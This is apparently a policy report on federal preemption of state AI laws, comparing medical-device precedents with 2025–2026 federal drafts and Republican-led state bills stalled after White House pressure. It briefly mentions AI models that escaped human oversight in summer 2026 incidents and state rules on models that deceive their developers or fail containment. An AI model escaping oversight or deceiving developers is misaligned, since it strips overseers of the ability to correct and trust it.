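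The Sprint Fidelis defibrillator lead shows how this can work. The FDA approved it in 2004 as a change to an earlier approved model. Medtronic stopped selling it in October 2007 because the wires were fracturing, which could give patients painful shocks or stop the defibrillator from working. By then surgeons had implanted about 268,000 worldwide. The withdrawal protected future patients but did not by itself compensate those who already had the lead. In October 2010, the same month those patients lost in the Eighth Circuit, Medtronic agreed to pay $268 million to settle about 8,100 claims, or roughly $33,000 per claim.

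Patients with the ASR, a metal hip implant that the FDA had cleared through a less demanding review, were paid much more. Its manufacturer recalled it in 2010 and agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to some 8,000 Americans, or roughly $300,000 each. The two groups' injuries differed, since all the hip patients had needed surgery to remove the implant, while many of the heart patients' leads had not failed. Still, preemption probably explains part of the gap, because only the hip patients could argue that their device's design was unsafe.

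Recall figures also suggest that full review leaves serious problems undetected. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, counted 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA thought could cause serious harm or death. Devices with premarket approval accounted for 21 of these recalls (19 per cent), but only 1 per cent of the devices authorised by the two main routes in 2005. These figures do not show that full review makes devices worse, because the FDA reserves it for products that are dangerous to begin with, and many of the recalled devices reached the market before 2005. But they do count against the idea that FDA approval is an adequate substitute for state law where the risk is highest.

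These figures cannot show whether *Riegel* itself led to more injuries or more innovation. Most federal appeals courts that had considered the issue were already blocking such claims before 2008, so comparing the years before and after the decision would understate the effect of preemption. Comparing approved devices with cleared ones is also unreliable, because the two groups carry different risks. The justices had no measurements either. Scalia inferred from the statute's wording that Congress cared more about patients who would suffer without new devices than about those injured by approved ones. Stevens replied that this was the Court's policy argument, not Congress's.

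Ginsburg proposed a less drastic way to respect the FDA's judgement. A manufacturer could present the FDA's approval of its device to the jury as evidence of due care. Most states already treated compliance with regulations as one factor to weigh. The manufacturer could also defeat a claim by showing that it actually conflicted with the FDA's decision. Juries would still sometimes reject designs that the FDA had good reason to approve, but patients would not lose every design claim before a court had looked at the evidence.

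## What would the proposed federal AI laws spare?

Congress has not passed a law preempting state AI rules, so no AI carve-out has the legal force of those for tobacco or medical devices. But since May 2025, members of Congress, the White House and the AI company Anthropic have all drafted terms for such a law, and state legislators have been able to see which state laws each draft would spare. Nearly all of the drafts would protect at least some state laws on child safety, but most of those written before late 2026 would have displaced laws like California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk.

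| Date | Text | Status | State child safety laws | State laws like SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Passed the House; the Senate removed it | Survive if general or criminal | Fall for ten years |
| June 2025 | Blackburn-Cruz compromise | Abandoned proposal | Survive unless they burden AI unduly | Fall for five years in states that take the federal money |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Presidential policy | Outside the preemption it asks for | Open to federal lawsuits and loss of funding |
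| December 2025 | Blackburn's summary | Proposal, later rewritten | Survive if generally applicable | Fall |
| March 2026 | Blackburn's draft | Discussion draft | Stronger ones survive | No express clause against them |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Policy recommendation | Survive if generally applicable | Probably fall, at least in part |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Disputed | Fall for three years |
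| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Survive | Fall |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Company proposal | Survive | Fall |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act | Proposals | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

### The moratorium of 2025

The House of Representatives passed the moratorium on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, as part of a large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill would have put almost no federal rules in their place.

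The proposal's exceptions mostly protected laws that helped the industry. A state could keep a law whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI. It could keep rules on its own purchasing only if they "streamline" procedures in a way that "facilitates" the adoption of AI, as Kraus notes in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation* (2026). A general law could survive if it treated AI the same way as other technology doing a comparable job.

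The House also exempted any provision that carried a criminal penalty. A legislature that wanted to keep a transparency rule for AI companies might therefore have made it a crime to break the rule, even if a civil fine would have worked as well.

The Senate had to change the text because it was using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but, under the Byrd rule, excludes provisions with no real effect on the federal budget. In June the Senate Commerce Committee made the moratorium a condition of money from a federal broadband programme, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. A later version attached the condition to $500 million in new broadband funding. A state could then have kept its AI laws by giving up the money.

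On June 29, Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas agreed on a compromise that cut the period to five years and named several kinds of law that states could keep. These included laws on deceptive business practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image or voice, but not laws on catastrophic risk. To qualify, a law also could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have undone much of the exception, since a child safety law written for chatbots burdens AI companies more than anyone else.

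Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

### What the executive order can do without Congress

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, with a proposed moratorium in the annual defence bill and a planned executive order on state AI laws. Members of Congress opposed both in a letter (Office of Representative Matsui, 2025). Congress left the moratorium out of the bill, but President Trump, who had declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", signed the order on December 11, 2025. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes the order's aim as a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

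An executive order cannot preempt state law by itself. The Supremacy Clause gives precedence to the Constitution, treaties and federal statutes, whereas this order is an instruction to federal officials. A federal agency's regulations can preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency that power. Trump therefore told officials to use powers they already had, or arguably had, against state AI laws.

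The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to deny states with those laws certain leftover money from the $42 billion broadband programme. It told other agencies to consider requiring states that receive discretionary grants not to enforce such laws while they have the money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its ban on deceptive conduct overrides state rules on what AI systems may output.

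Each of these methods has legal weaknesses. One argument the order gives the task force is that state AI laws interfere with interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a similar challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. States could also argue that only Congress may attach new conditions to money it has already approved. Even if the federal government would eventually lose, a state legislature considering an AI bill now has to weigh the cost of a federal lawsuit and the possible loss of a grant.

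In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, so the case did not depend on preemption. Colorado has since replaced the law with one that Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. The lawsuit was only one source of pressure, since Colorado had already delayed the law and was expected to amend it.

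The order's exceptions limit only the preemption statute that it directed White House advisers to recommend to Congress. The advisers were not to propose preempting "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure, or a state's own purchase and use of AI. The exceptions do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from calling one onerous. A state that writes its AI bill as a child safety measure may therefore gain political protection from the order, but it could still be sued.

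### Senator Blackburn's two versions

Blackburn began circulating her own federal plan in the same month. According to her office's summary, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, one section would have required large frontier developers to write plans for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. The same section would have preempted state regulation of how frontier developers manage that risk. Elsewhere, the plan would have preserved any "generally applicable law", including common law.

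The summary proposed replacing state rules with federal ones. The 2025 moratorium preempted nearly all AI regulation and then listed exceptions. Blackburn took the reverse approach in one respect, naming catastrophic risk as a subject that states could no longer regulate.

Her full draft, the Office of Senator Blackburn's *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, followed in March 2026. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) reports that she had worked on it with the White House. The draft would preserve state chatbot laws that protect users at least as well as the federal rules. Its product liability rules would displace state law only where the two conflict. But its table of contents lists no counterpart to the December section on catastrophic risk.

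The March draft instead has a title on advanced AI systems, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing these systems, and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. The title has no preemption clause, and the draft does not expressly displace state laws like SB 53, though courts might still find that a particular state rule conflicted with the federal programme. The December summary is therefore out of date on the risk to those laws.

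### The White House framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a three-page framework containing the recommendations that the executive order had called for. The framework has no legal force. It asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, from penalising developers when someone else uses their models illegally, and from unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without AI.

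The first of these requests is the main threat to state rules on catastrophic risk. Kraus suggests it could reach SB 53's requirement that developers publish and follow safety plans, since those plans cover work done while building a model. The requirement to report serious incidents might survive because it also covers models already in use. Under the framework, a state might be able to make companies report dangerous incidents but not plan for them.

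The White House proposed little to replace the state rules that preemption would remove. It asked Congress to give national security agencies the technical skill to understand frontier models, but it opposed any new federal body with power to write AI regulations.

The framework would let states keep their zoning powers over data centres and their authority over how public bodies, such as schools and the police, use AI. It would also let them enforce "laws of general applicability", including laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. Experts on AI preemption disagree about which laws count as generally applicable.

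### What counts as a generally applicable law?

Almost everyone agrees that a generally applicable law does not single out AI. State laws against murder or fraud would easily pass this test. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock 2025) concludes that SB 53 would probably fail it because it places new duties specifically on AI companies.

The difficult cases are laws that are closely related to AI but do not mention it. For example, Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act of 2024 because AI had made it easy to copy an artist's voice, but the act forbids unauthorized copying by any technological means. A court would call the act general if it looked only at the text, but might not if it considered why the legislature passed it. Bullock also raises the case of an older law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies. He found no court decisions that come close to settling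 these questions for AI.

The ambiguity matters for child safety laws. Suppose a state requires companion chatbots to stop talking about suicide with children and refer them to a crisis line. If "generally applicable" has its usual meaning, the law does not qualify, because it is written for chatbots. But the framework lists laws to protect children as an example of what states may enforce, which could mean that Congress should treat all such laws as general. Kraus finds the narrower reading plausible, partly because another passage refers to "generally applicable laws protecting children" and gives bans on child sexual abuse material as its example. The narrower reading is hard to reconcile with the executive order, in which Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting state AI laws on child safety.

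The June 2025 compromise had the same problem. It listed child online safety laws as examples of generally applicable laws, then added the condition about undue burdens. Blackburn's 2026 draft has a broader exception, since it describes generally applicable law as including provisions that "may address artificial intelligence". Drafters have evidently used "generally applicable" for several different exceptions.

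*Riegel* gives states another reason for caution, because an exception for laws of "general applicability" did not save the patient's lawsuit in that case. Some AI drafts avoid that result by exempting common law by name. Congress would be safer doing the same for child safety and any other subject it wants to leave to the states.

### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April, had persuaded her to support the bill.

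The draft would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report safety incidents and hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department. It would also have raised CAISI's annual funding from $15 million to $100 million. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years.

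In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the effect on the main frontier safety laws, in California, New York and Illinois, as "federalizing" them. State attorneys general could have enforced the new federal duties alongside the Justice Department. DLA Piper was more cautious in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), advising that the wording "could preempt" the three laws.

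Unlike the moratorium, this exchange would have kept catastrophic risk in the law. Bullock thinks the federal rules would have been stronger than the state ones, because the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for the published plans. He notes that xAI satisfies SB 53 with a bare-bones document that describes its precautions only in general terms. The Illinois law requires audits but does not explicitly empower the state to write detailed rules for auditors, who might compete to be the least troublesome.

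Bullock still judged the draft harmful on balance, mainly because of the laws it would have stopped states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029. He saw the existing state laws as a foundation for stronger ones as the risks grew. A federal standard written in 2026 could have quickly become outdated, and Congress has been much slower than the states to pass AI laws. The three-year limit would have reduced this problem, but three years is a long time for a technology changing so fast.

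He would have accepted a narrower exchange than the draft proposed. Under it, federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports would have displaced only state rules on the same subjects.

### How broad is "specifically regulating"?

The draft would have stopped states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy. It defined deployment as making the model available "for use, copying, or combination with other software". A carve-out would have preserved state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model. The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* also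 quotes the carve-out's wording.

Bullock reads the bar broadly. He accepts that "specifically regulating" covers less than "relating to", but thinks it covers more than "expressly regulates", the test for displacing state laws in the federal law on spam email. Courts would probably apply a functional test, as the Supreme Court did to California's pork ban in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. If a company could realistically obey a state law only by changing how it trains a model, the law would probably be preempted, even if it was addressed to companies that merely offer the model to the public.

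On this reading, the draft would almost certainly have preempted Colorado's new law on automated decisions and parts of a Texas AI law. It might also have preempted some state laws on chatbots and children, such as Idaho's, if operators could comply only through training or fine-tuning.

*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply on the blog Out of Control, argues that Bullock repeatedly leaves out the word "model". The draft defines a model as the numerical values, or weights, that a system learns from its training data. A chatbot or a hiring tool is a system built around a model, and most companies that make such products use a model someone else trained. Dozens of significant new frontier models appear each year, compared with hundreds of thousands, or possibly millions, of AI systems.

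State laws often use "developer" for anyone who builds an AI product. Under the federal draft, much of that work would count as deployment, so the carve-out would protect state laws about it. Idaho's law, for example, requires operators to make disclosures, respond properly to users who mention suicide and provide safety measures for minors. An operator can do all this with filters, account settings and instructions to the chatbot, without retraining the model. The law also says a model's developer is not liable for violations by another company that operates a chatbot.

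The Texas law, known as TRAIGA, forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. Under Bullock's reading, the state is telling developers what they may not build. If a company trains its own image model, the state is then controlling the company's training objectives, which the draft expressly counts as part of model development. The draft would therefore preempt the ban, at least for that company.

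Under the narrow reading, the ban would survive because Texas regulates systems, not models. The state's attorney general also cannot seek a civil penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. By this argument, Texas is regulating activity after deployment, which the carve-out protects.

The point about systems probably protects the ban from preemption for companies that build on someone else's model. The point about penalties is weaker because it concerns when Texas can punish a company, while the forbidden act is still developing the system. California lost with a similar argument about timing in *National Meat*, but the AI draft has an express carve-out for later activities that the meat statute lacked, so a court might still side with Texas. The exception for generally applicable laws is a less certain defence. Trahan's office lists laws on child sexual abuse material among the general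 laws the draft would preserve, but this Texas provision is written specifically for AI.

The sponsors' examples also count against a very narrow reading of the draft's preemption. Trahan's office says the draft would partly preempt California's SB 942, which requires companies with more than a million monthly users to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. That requirement seems much more about a finished product than about training a model. If Trahan's office thought the draft reached part of that law, a judge could reasonably think it reached other product rules too.

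The narrow reading fits the draft's definitions better for most laws on chatbots, hiring tools and other products. But on either reading, the draft would have preempted at least the main provisions of the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, so the dispute was about which other state laws it would have preempted.

Another argument in the reply is that a state would not be evading the statute by regulating deployment instead of development, since the draft encourages states to do that. The text supports this, because the legislature would be redesigning its rule to fit a boundary that Congress had chosen. But the redesigned rule would still have to pass the functional test if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

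### The FRONTIER Act narrows the target

On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the draft's frontier AI provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, presents the bill as a risk-based national framework. The sponsors had taken comments for seven weeks and had narrowed the preemption of state law, according to a press release on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional announcements.

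As introduced, the bill would have preempted state laws on frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois, while expressly preserving child safety laws and some others (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). These terms were close to the narrower exchange that Bullock had wanted, and they removed much of the uncertainty for Idaho and other states with chatbot laws.

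The change did not protect state rules on catastrophic risk, which were by then almost the only rules still subject to preemption. Child safety laws have many supporters in both parties, and a sponsor who threatens them loses votes. State frontier laws have fewer defenders, and the sponsors could point to federal duties that would replace them. Each round of bargaining had therefore narrowed preemption but left the frontier laws subject to it.

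Congress did not act quickly on the bill. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees during the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). As of September 10, senators from both parties were preparing a safety bill that they hoped to introduce within days (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

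A coalition of advocacy groups quickly told the Senate that it wanted such a bill to include binding federal safety standards and mandatory independent audits. In its letter of September 16, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition also asked Congress to set a "strong floor" and let states go further. The signatories included consumer and child safety groups as well as organisations that work on catastrophic risk. They cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight, and warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

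### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, Politico published a bill that Anthropic, one of the companies that state frontier laws regulate, had been circulating privately to lawmakers. The bill had no official standing. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have preempted state laws on frontier AI and expressly preserved child safety laws. It would also have required outside evaluations of frontier models, but the evaluators could have certified themselves without a licence.

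One provision in the draft went further than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim reports that it would have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The provision seems to have been aimed at the orders judges can sometimes issue to make a company stop a dangerous activity before anyone is hurt. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said it would probably make such orders harder to get.

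Under the draft, the federal government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court. The judge would have had to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm from leaving the model available. The Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what made a model safe. Because the draft also displaced state law, only a new act of Congress could have tightened the rules.

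The draft included useful provisions on company security, failures to contain a model, and the risks of automating AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Three bills without a ceiling

By early December 2026 the leading proposals had changed direction. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three frontier AI bills and finds that none would preempt stronger state laws. It calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

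Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the proposals and contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who led the original bill with her, has not formally joined the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. But most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The bill would leave stronger state laws in force, so those laws could keep applying during the delay.

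Under any of the three bills, a state could write a stricter rule on catastrophic risk without calling it a child safety measure. A court could still find the rule impliedly preempted. If a federal regulator approved a model and a state then forbade its release, the developer could argue that the state was obstructing a federal decision. Honda won with that kind of argument over air bags, despite a savings clause. A bill's sponsors would therefore have to say clearly that federal approval does not stop a state from demanding more.

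None of the three bills is law. Hashim and colleagues count only the SAFE AI Act as bipartisan, which suggests that the Senate effort reported in September had not yet produced a bill with sponsors from both parties. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will expire. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills in the next Congress, and the new drafts could restore preemption.

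## What have states written since the AI carve-outs were announced?

In January 2026, about six weeks after President Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws, Republican legislators in Utah and Tennessee introduced bills that would each have required frontier developers to publish plans for preventing mass casualties and chatbot companies to publish plans for protecting children. The order had told White House advisers to leave child safety laws out of their preemption proposal, so only the child safety half of each bill fell within the carve-out. Neither bill became law, although Congress had not preempted any of their provisions.

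### Utah's two safety plans

Utah Representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), borrowed most of its definitions from California's SB 53. Its thresholds for computing power, revenue, casualties and property damage are essentially the same. The bill left out California's condition that a model's help with a weapon be expert-level, so its definition was slightly broader.

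A large frontier developer would have had to publish a safety plan and follow it. The plan would have described how the company decides that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, how it reduces the danger and how it uses outside assessors. It would also have covered the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models used only internally. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments.

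The child protection plan applied to a large frontier developer that also ran a "covered chatbot", meaning a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The company had to manage the risk that its chatbot would treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human did the same.

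The bill listed seven things that a child protection plan must describe, and each has a close counterpart among the ten listed for the public safety plan. The other three concern the decision to deploy a model, the security of its weights and its internal use. The drafters therefore seem to have adapted the child protection plan from the public safety plan. Oddly for a child safety measure, the bill would not have required a plan from a company that ran a popular companion chatbot on someone else's model, because that company was not a frontier developer.

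Large frontier developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical incident put lives at imminent risk. They would also have had to send the office a report every three months on catastrophic risk from internal use, and to give employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. Civil penalties would have been up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Fiefia's substitute text, dated January 28 and published by the Utah Legislature, kept the two plans and added an account, funded partly by penalties, to pay for enforcement.

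### A one-sentence memo

A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to the state Senate's majority leader, Kirk Cullimore. Its whole argument is one sentence declaring categorical opposition to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". Officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A source told Axios that the officials had offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable.

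The House majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means setting it aside during floor debate. It never received a final vote, according to UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*. House Speaker Mike Schultz said he could understand the administration's concern about a state writing rules that touched on national security. That concern applies to the catastrophic-risk half of the bill but not to the child protection half, which also stalled.

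Fiefia had a second bill in the same session, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act. It would have required chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human, barred chatbots from promoting suicide or sexual behaviour to them, and required crisis resources for users who mentioned suicide. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that the bill had cleared the House by late February and that Schultz said the House would "for sure" go ahead with it. The legislature was advancing this child safety bill in the same weeks that it was shelving Fiefia's combined bill.

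This is good evidence that subject matter affected a bill's chances in Utah. But pairing the child protection plan with the public safety plan did not shield the latter from the White House, and it probably caused Utah to lose the child protection plan too. The companion bill did not replace either plan, because it regulated what a chatbot may say to a minor and did not require companies to assess their models or report incidents.

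### Tennessee's bill before the cuts

Tennessee's version was the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. Senator Ken Yager sponsored it as SB 2171, and House Deputy Speaker Jason Zachary sponsored it as HB 1898. Legilist's *HB 1898* (2026), a detailed summary from a bill-tracking site, describes duties for frontier developers that closely match Utah's, including the public safety plan and the penalties of up to $3 million.

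Tennessee's child safety duties applied to more companies than Utah's. They covered any company with at least $25 million in annual revenue whose chatbot had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors, even if the company had not trained a frontier model. But the summary defines a child safety risk in terms of a chatbot "operated by the frontier developer". The phrase seems to be left over from a text like Utah's, and it could have let some smaller chatbot companies argue that they had no child safety risks to report.

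Zachary told the House Commerce Committee that the bill covered both catastrophic risks from frontier models and harm to children from chatbots, according to Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting. The committee approved the bill 20 to 0. LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026) shows that two other House panels approved it in March, 7 to 0 and 11 to 0. FastDemocracy (2026) lists a 9 to 0 vote from around the same time, probably in the Senate Judiciary Committee, where Yager had promoted the bill on March 24.

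The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, criticized the bill's catastrophic-risk terms as outdated. In its letter on the bill, *HB 1898* (2026), CCIA argued that California and New York had abandoned similar language after negotiating with industry. That claim seems inconsistent with the definition in Legilist's summary, which has nearly the same casualty figure, damage figure and list of causes as the law California enacted.

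### What the amendment removed

The White House called Yager on the morning of April 7, hours before the Senate Commerce and Labor Committee took up his bill. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on the administration's approaches to Republican states, quotes him telling the committee, "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House." He said the bill no longer regulated companies simply for being frontier developers and now covered "only chatbots."

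Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), also AI-written, lists what remained. Set against Legilist's summary of the earlier text, the changes were as follows:

| Provision | Before April 7 | After the committee's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan for catastrophic risks | Required of large frontier developers | Removed |
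| Risk assessments published before release | Catastrophic risk and child safety | Child safety |
| Quarterly reports on models used internally | Required of large frontier developers | Removed |
| Incident reports to the attorney general within 15 days | Frontier developers and chatbot providers | Chatbot providers |
| Child safety plan | Chatbots with a million users and $25 million in revenue | Same |
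| Highest penalty per violation | $3 million for frontier developers, $50,000 for chatbot providers | $50,000 |
| Compliance with equivalent federal rules | Accepted for incident reporting | Accepted |

The committee removed the catastrophic-risk duties rather than rewriting them in a form that might fit the child safety category, and it left the child safety duties almost as they were. The removed duties included the bill's only rules on stolen model weights, on models that deceive their developers and on dangerous systems that a company has not released.

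The committee approved the narrower bill 6 to 3, and the three votes against it were the first recorded opposition to the bill. The House kept the broader text for another nine days. CCIA was still objecting to its catastrophic-risk terms on April 10. On April 13, CCAGW (2026), a group that campaigns against government waste, complained that developers would have to publish how they set thresholds for assessing risk.

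On April 16 the House adopted a third amendment 92 to 1 and passed the bill 94 to 0. The amendment almost certainly made the same cuts. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) gives it the drafting number 17065 and dates its official cost estimate to April 7, the day of the White House call. BillTrack50's tracking page, *TN SB2171* (2026), shows the same number on a Senate amendment filed three days later.

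The narrower bill still failed. On April 15, the day before the House vote, the Senate sent its version back to committee, where it died when the session ended. *Research Plan* (2026), from the state research body TACIR, confirms the outcome. Two other chatbot bills became orders for further study. One of them would originally have made it a felony to knowingly train an AI system in ways that might encourage suicide. The only new chatbot law forbids a chatbot to present itself as a qualified mental health professional. Tennessee therefore enacted neither half of the original bill, and fitting the category spared from preemption was not enough to get a bill passed.

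### Did the bill fit the carve-out?

On April 14, between the Senate committee's vote and the House's, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, an AI safety policy nonprofit, argued to Tennessee's AI advisory council that the bill fell within the administration's carve-outs. He said it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies build their models. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), which reports his remarks, still describes catastrophic-risk plans as part of the bill and attributes to the amendments revenue thresholds that were in the earlier text. Yager's account of his own amendment is therefore the better guide to what the Senate was considering.

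NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, took the opposite view in two rounds of testimony. In March, it told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the public safety plans, the catastrophic-risk disclosures and the penalties for frontier developers fell "well outside any child safety exception". NetChoice (2026) argued in the same testimony that even the child safety duties did not qualify, because rules written for large chatbots are not the generally applicable laws that the White House framework would spare.

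NetChoice was right about the catastrophic-risk duties, because a plan for preventing a biological attack fits none of the executive order's exceptions. Transparency is not an exception either, so Doris's argument about transparency did not help the bill. His argument about design was better, because the framework asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and the bill did not tell companies how to train models. But the original bill did require plans for models that companies had not yet released, and a court could well treat that as regulating development.

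The child safety duties are a closer question, since NetChoice's reading fits the framework's wording and Doris's reading fits the order's wording. The White House appears to have sided with Doris, because its suggested amendment left those duties in place. NetChoice (2026) dropped the argument about general applicability from its April 6 testimony and focused on the frontier duties.

Some of the group's other objections were weaker. It warned that a Nashville startup with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding would have to hire auditors and write catastrophic-risk assessments. The bill would have required nothing of such a company, because it would have been neither a frontier developer nor a chatbot provider with $25 million in revenue.

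Tennessee's sponsors had also prepared for preemption without changing the bill's subject. Doris described the clause on equivalent federal rules as "a bridge to potential federal action". CCIA reports that the House text went further and would have voided the whole law once Congress enacted a federal AI framework. Such a clause lets a state protect people until Congress acts and avoid a later fight over preemption, but the state loses its rules even if the federal ones are weaker. CCIA still opposed the bill, arguing that Congress might take years and that companies would bear the costs until then.

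### Nebraska, Florida and Missouri

Nebraska followed much the same course as Tennessee. Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083, the Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, originally included duties like those in California and New York. Axios reports that White House officials pressed for changes and that an amendment narrowed the bill to chatbots.

The administration's opposition extended beyond frontier bills. In February it contacted Florida's House speaker, Daniel Perez, and his staff about opposing an AI bill that included protections for minors and was backed by Governor Ron DeSantis, according to the Daily Signal report *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). This gave Florida's legislators reason to doubt that child safety provisions would keep the White House from opposing a bill. A separate bill on companion chatbots, which would have required accounts and age checks, died in a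 Senate committee on March 13 (Florida Senate, *SB 1344*, 2026).

In Missouri, Senator Joe Nicola's bill would have made the owner or operator of an AI system responsible for harm the system caused, denied AI legal personhood and banned harmful deepfake videos. Two fellow Republicans held it up on the floor, citing the executive order and the risk that Missouri would lose federal broadband funds. Mitchell puts the sum at almost $90 million, whereas MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, a review of the spring's disputes, puts it at $900 million.

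Nicola then called the White House himself. Alex Meyer, its director of intergovernmental affairs, told him that the bill was too broad and some of its penalties "a bit steep". By April Nicola was on his eleventh draft, willing to soften the duties on developers but not the rules on deepfakes. He was trying to make the bill less burdensome rather than move it towards child safety, as one would expect from a legislator worried about funding and about whether the White House would object.

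### New York and Illinois went ahead

New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws after the executive order without presenting catastrophic risk as a child safety problem. The order's threats and its child safety exception applied to them as much as to Tennessee. This suggests that the carve-out alone is not enough to make states stop regulating catastrophic risk.

New York is the weaker of the two examples because its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, six months before the order. Only the final amendments and the governor's signature came afterwards. Illinois legislators already knew the order's terms when they gave their bill final approval.

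Democrats control both state governments. The bills that shrank or stalled after White House contact came from Republican sponsors, who had more to lose by defying a Republican president. Axios describes legislators who wanted AI safeguards but did not want to cross the White House. Because the carve-out was the same everywhere, party loyalty is a much better explanation for why some states gave way and others did not.

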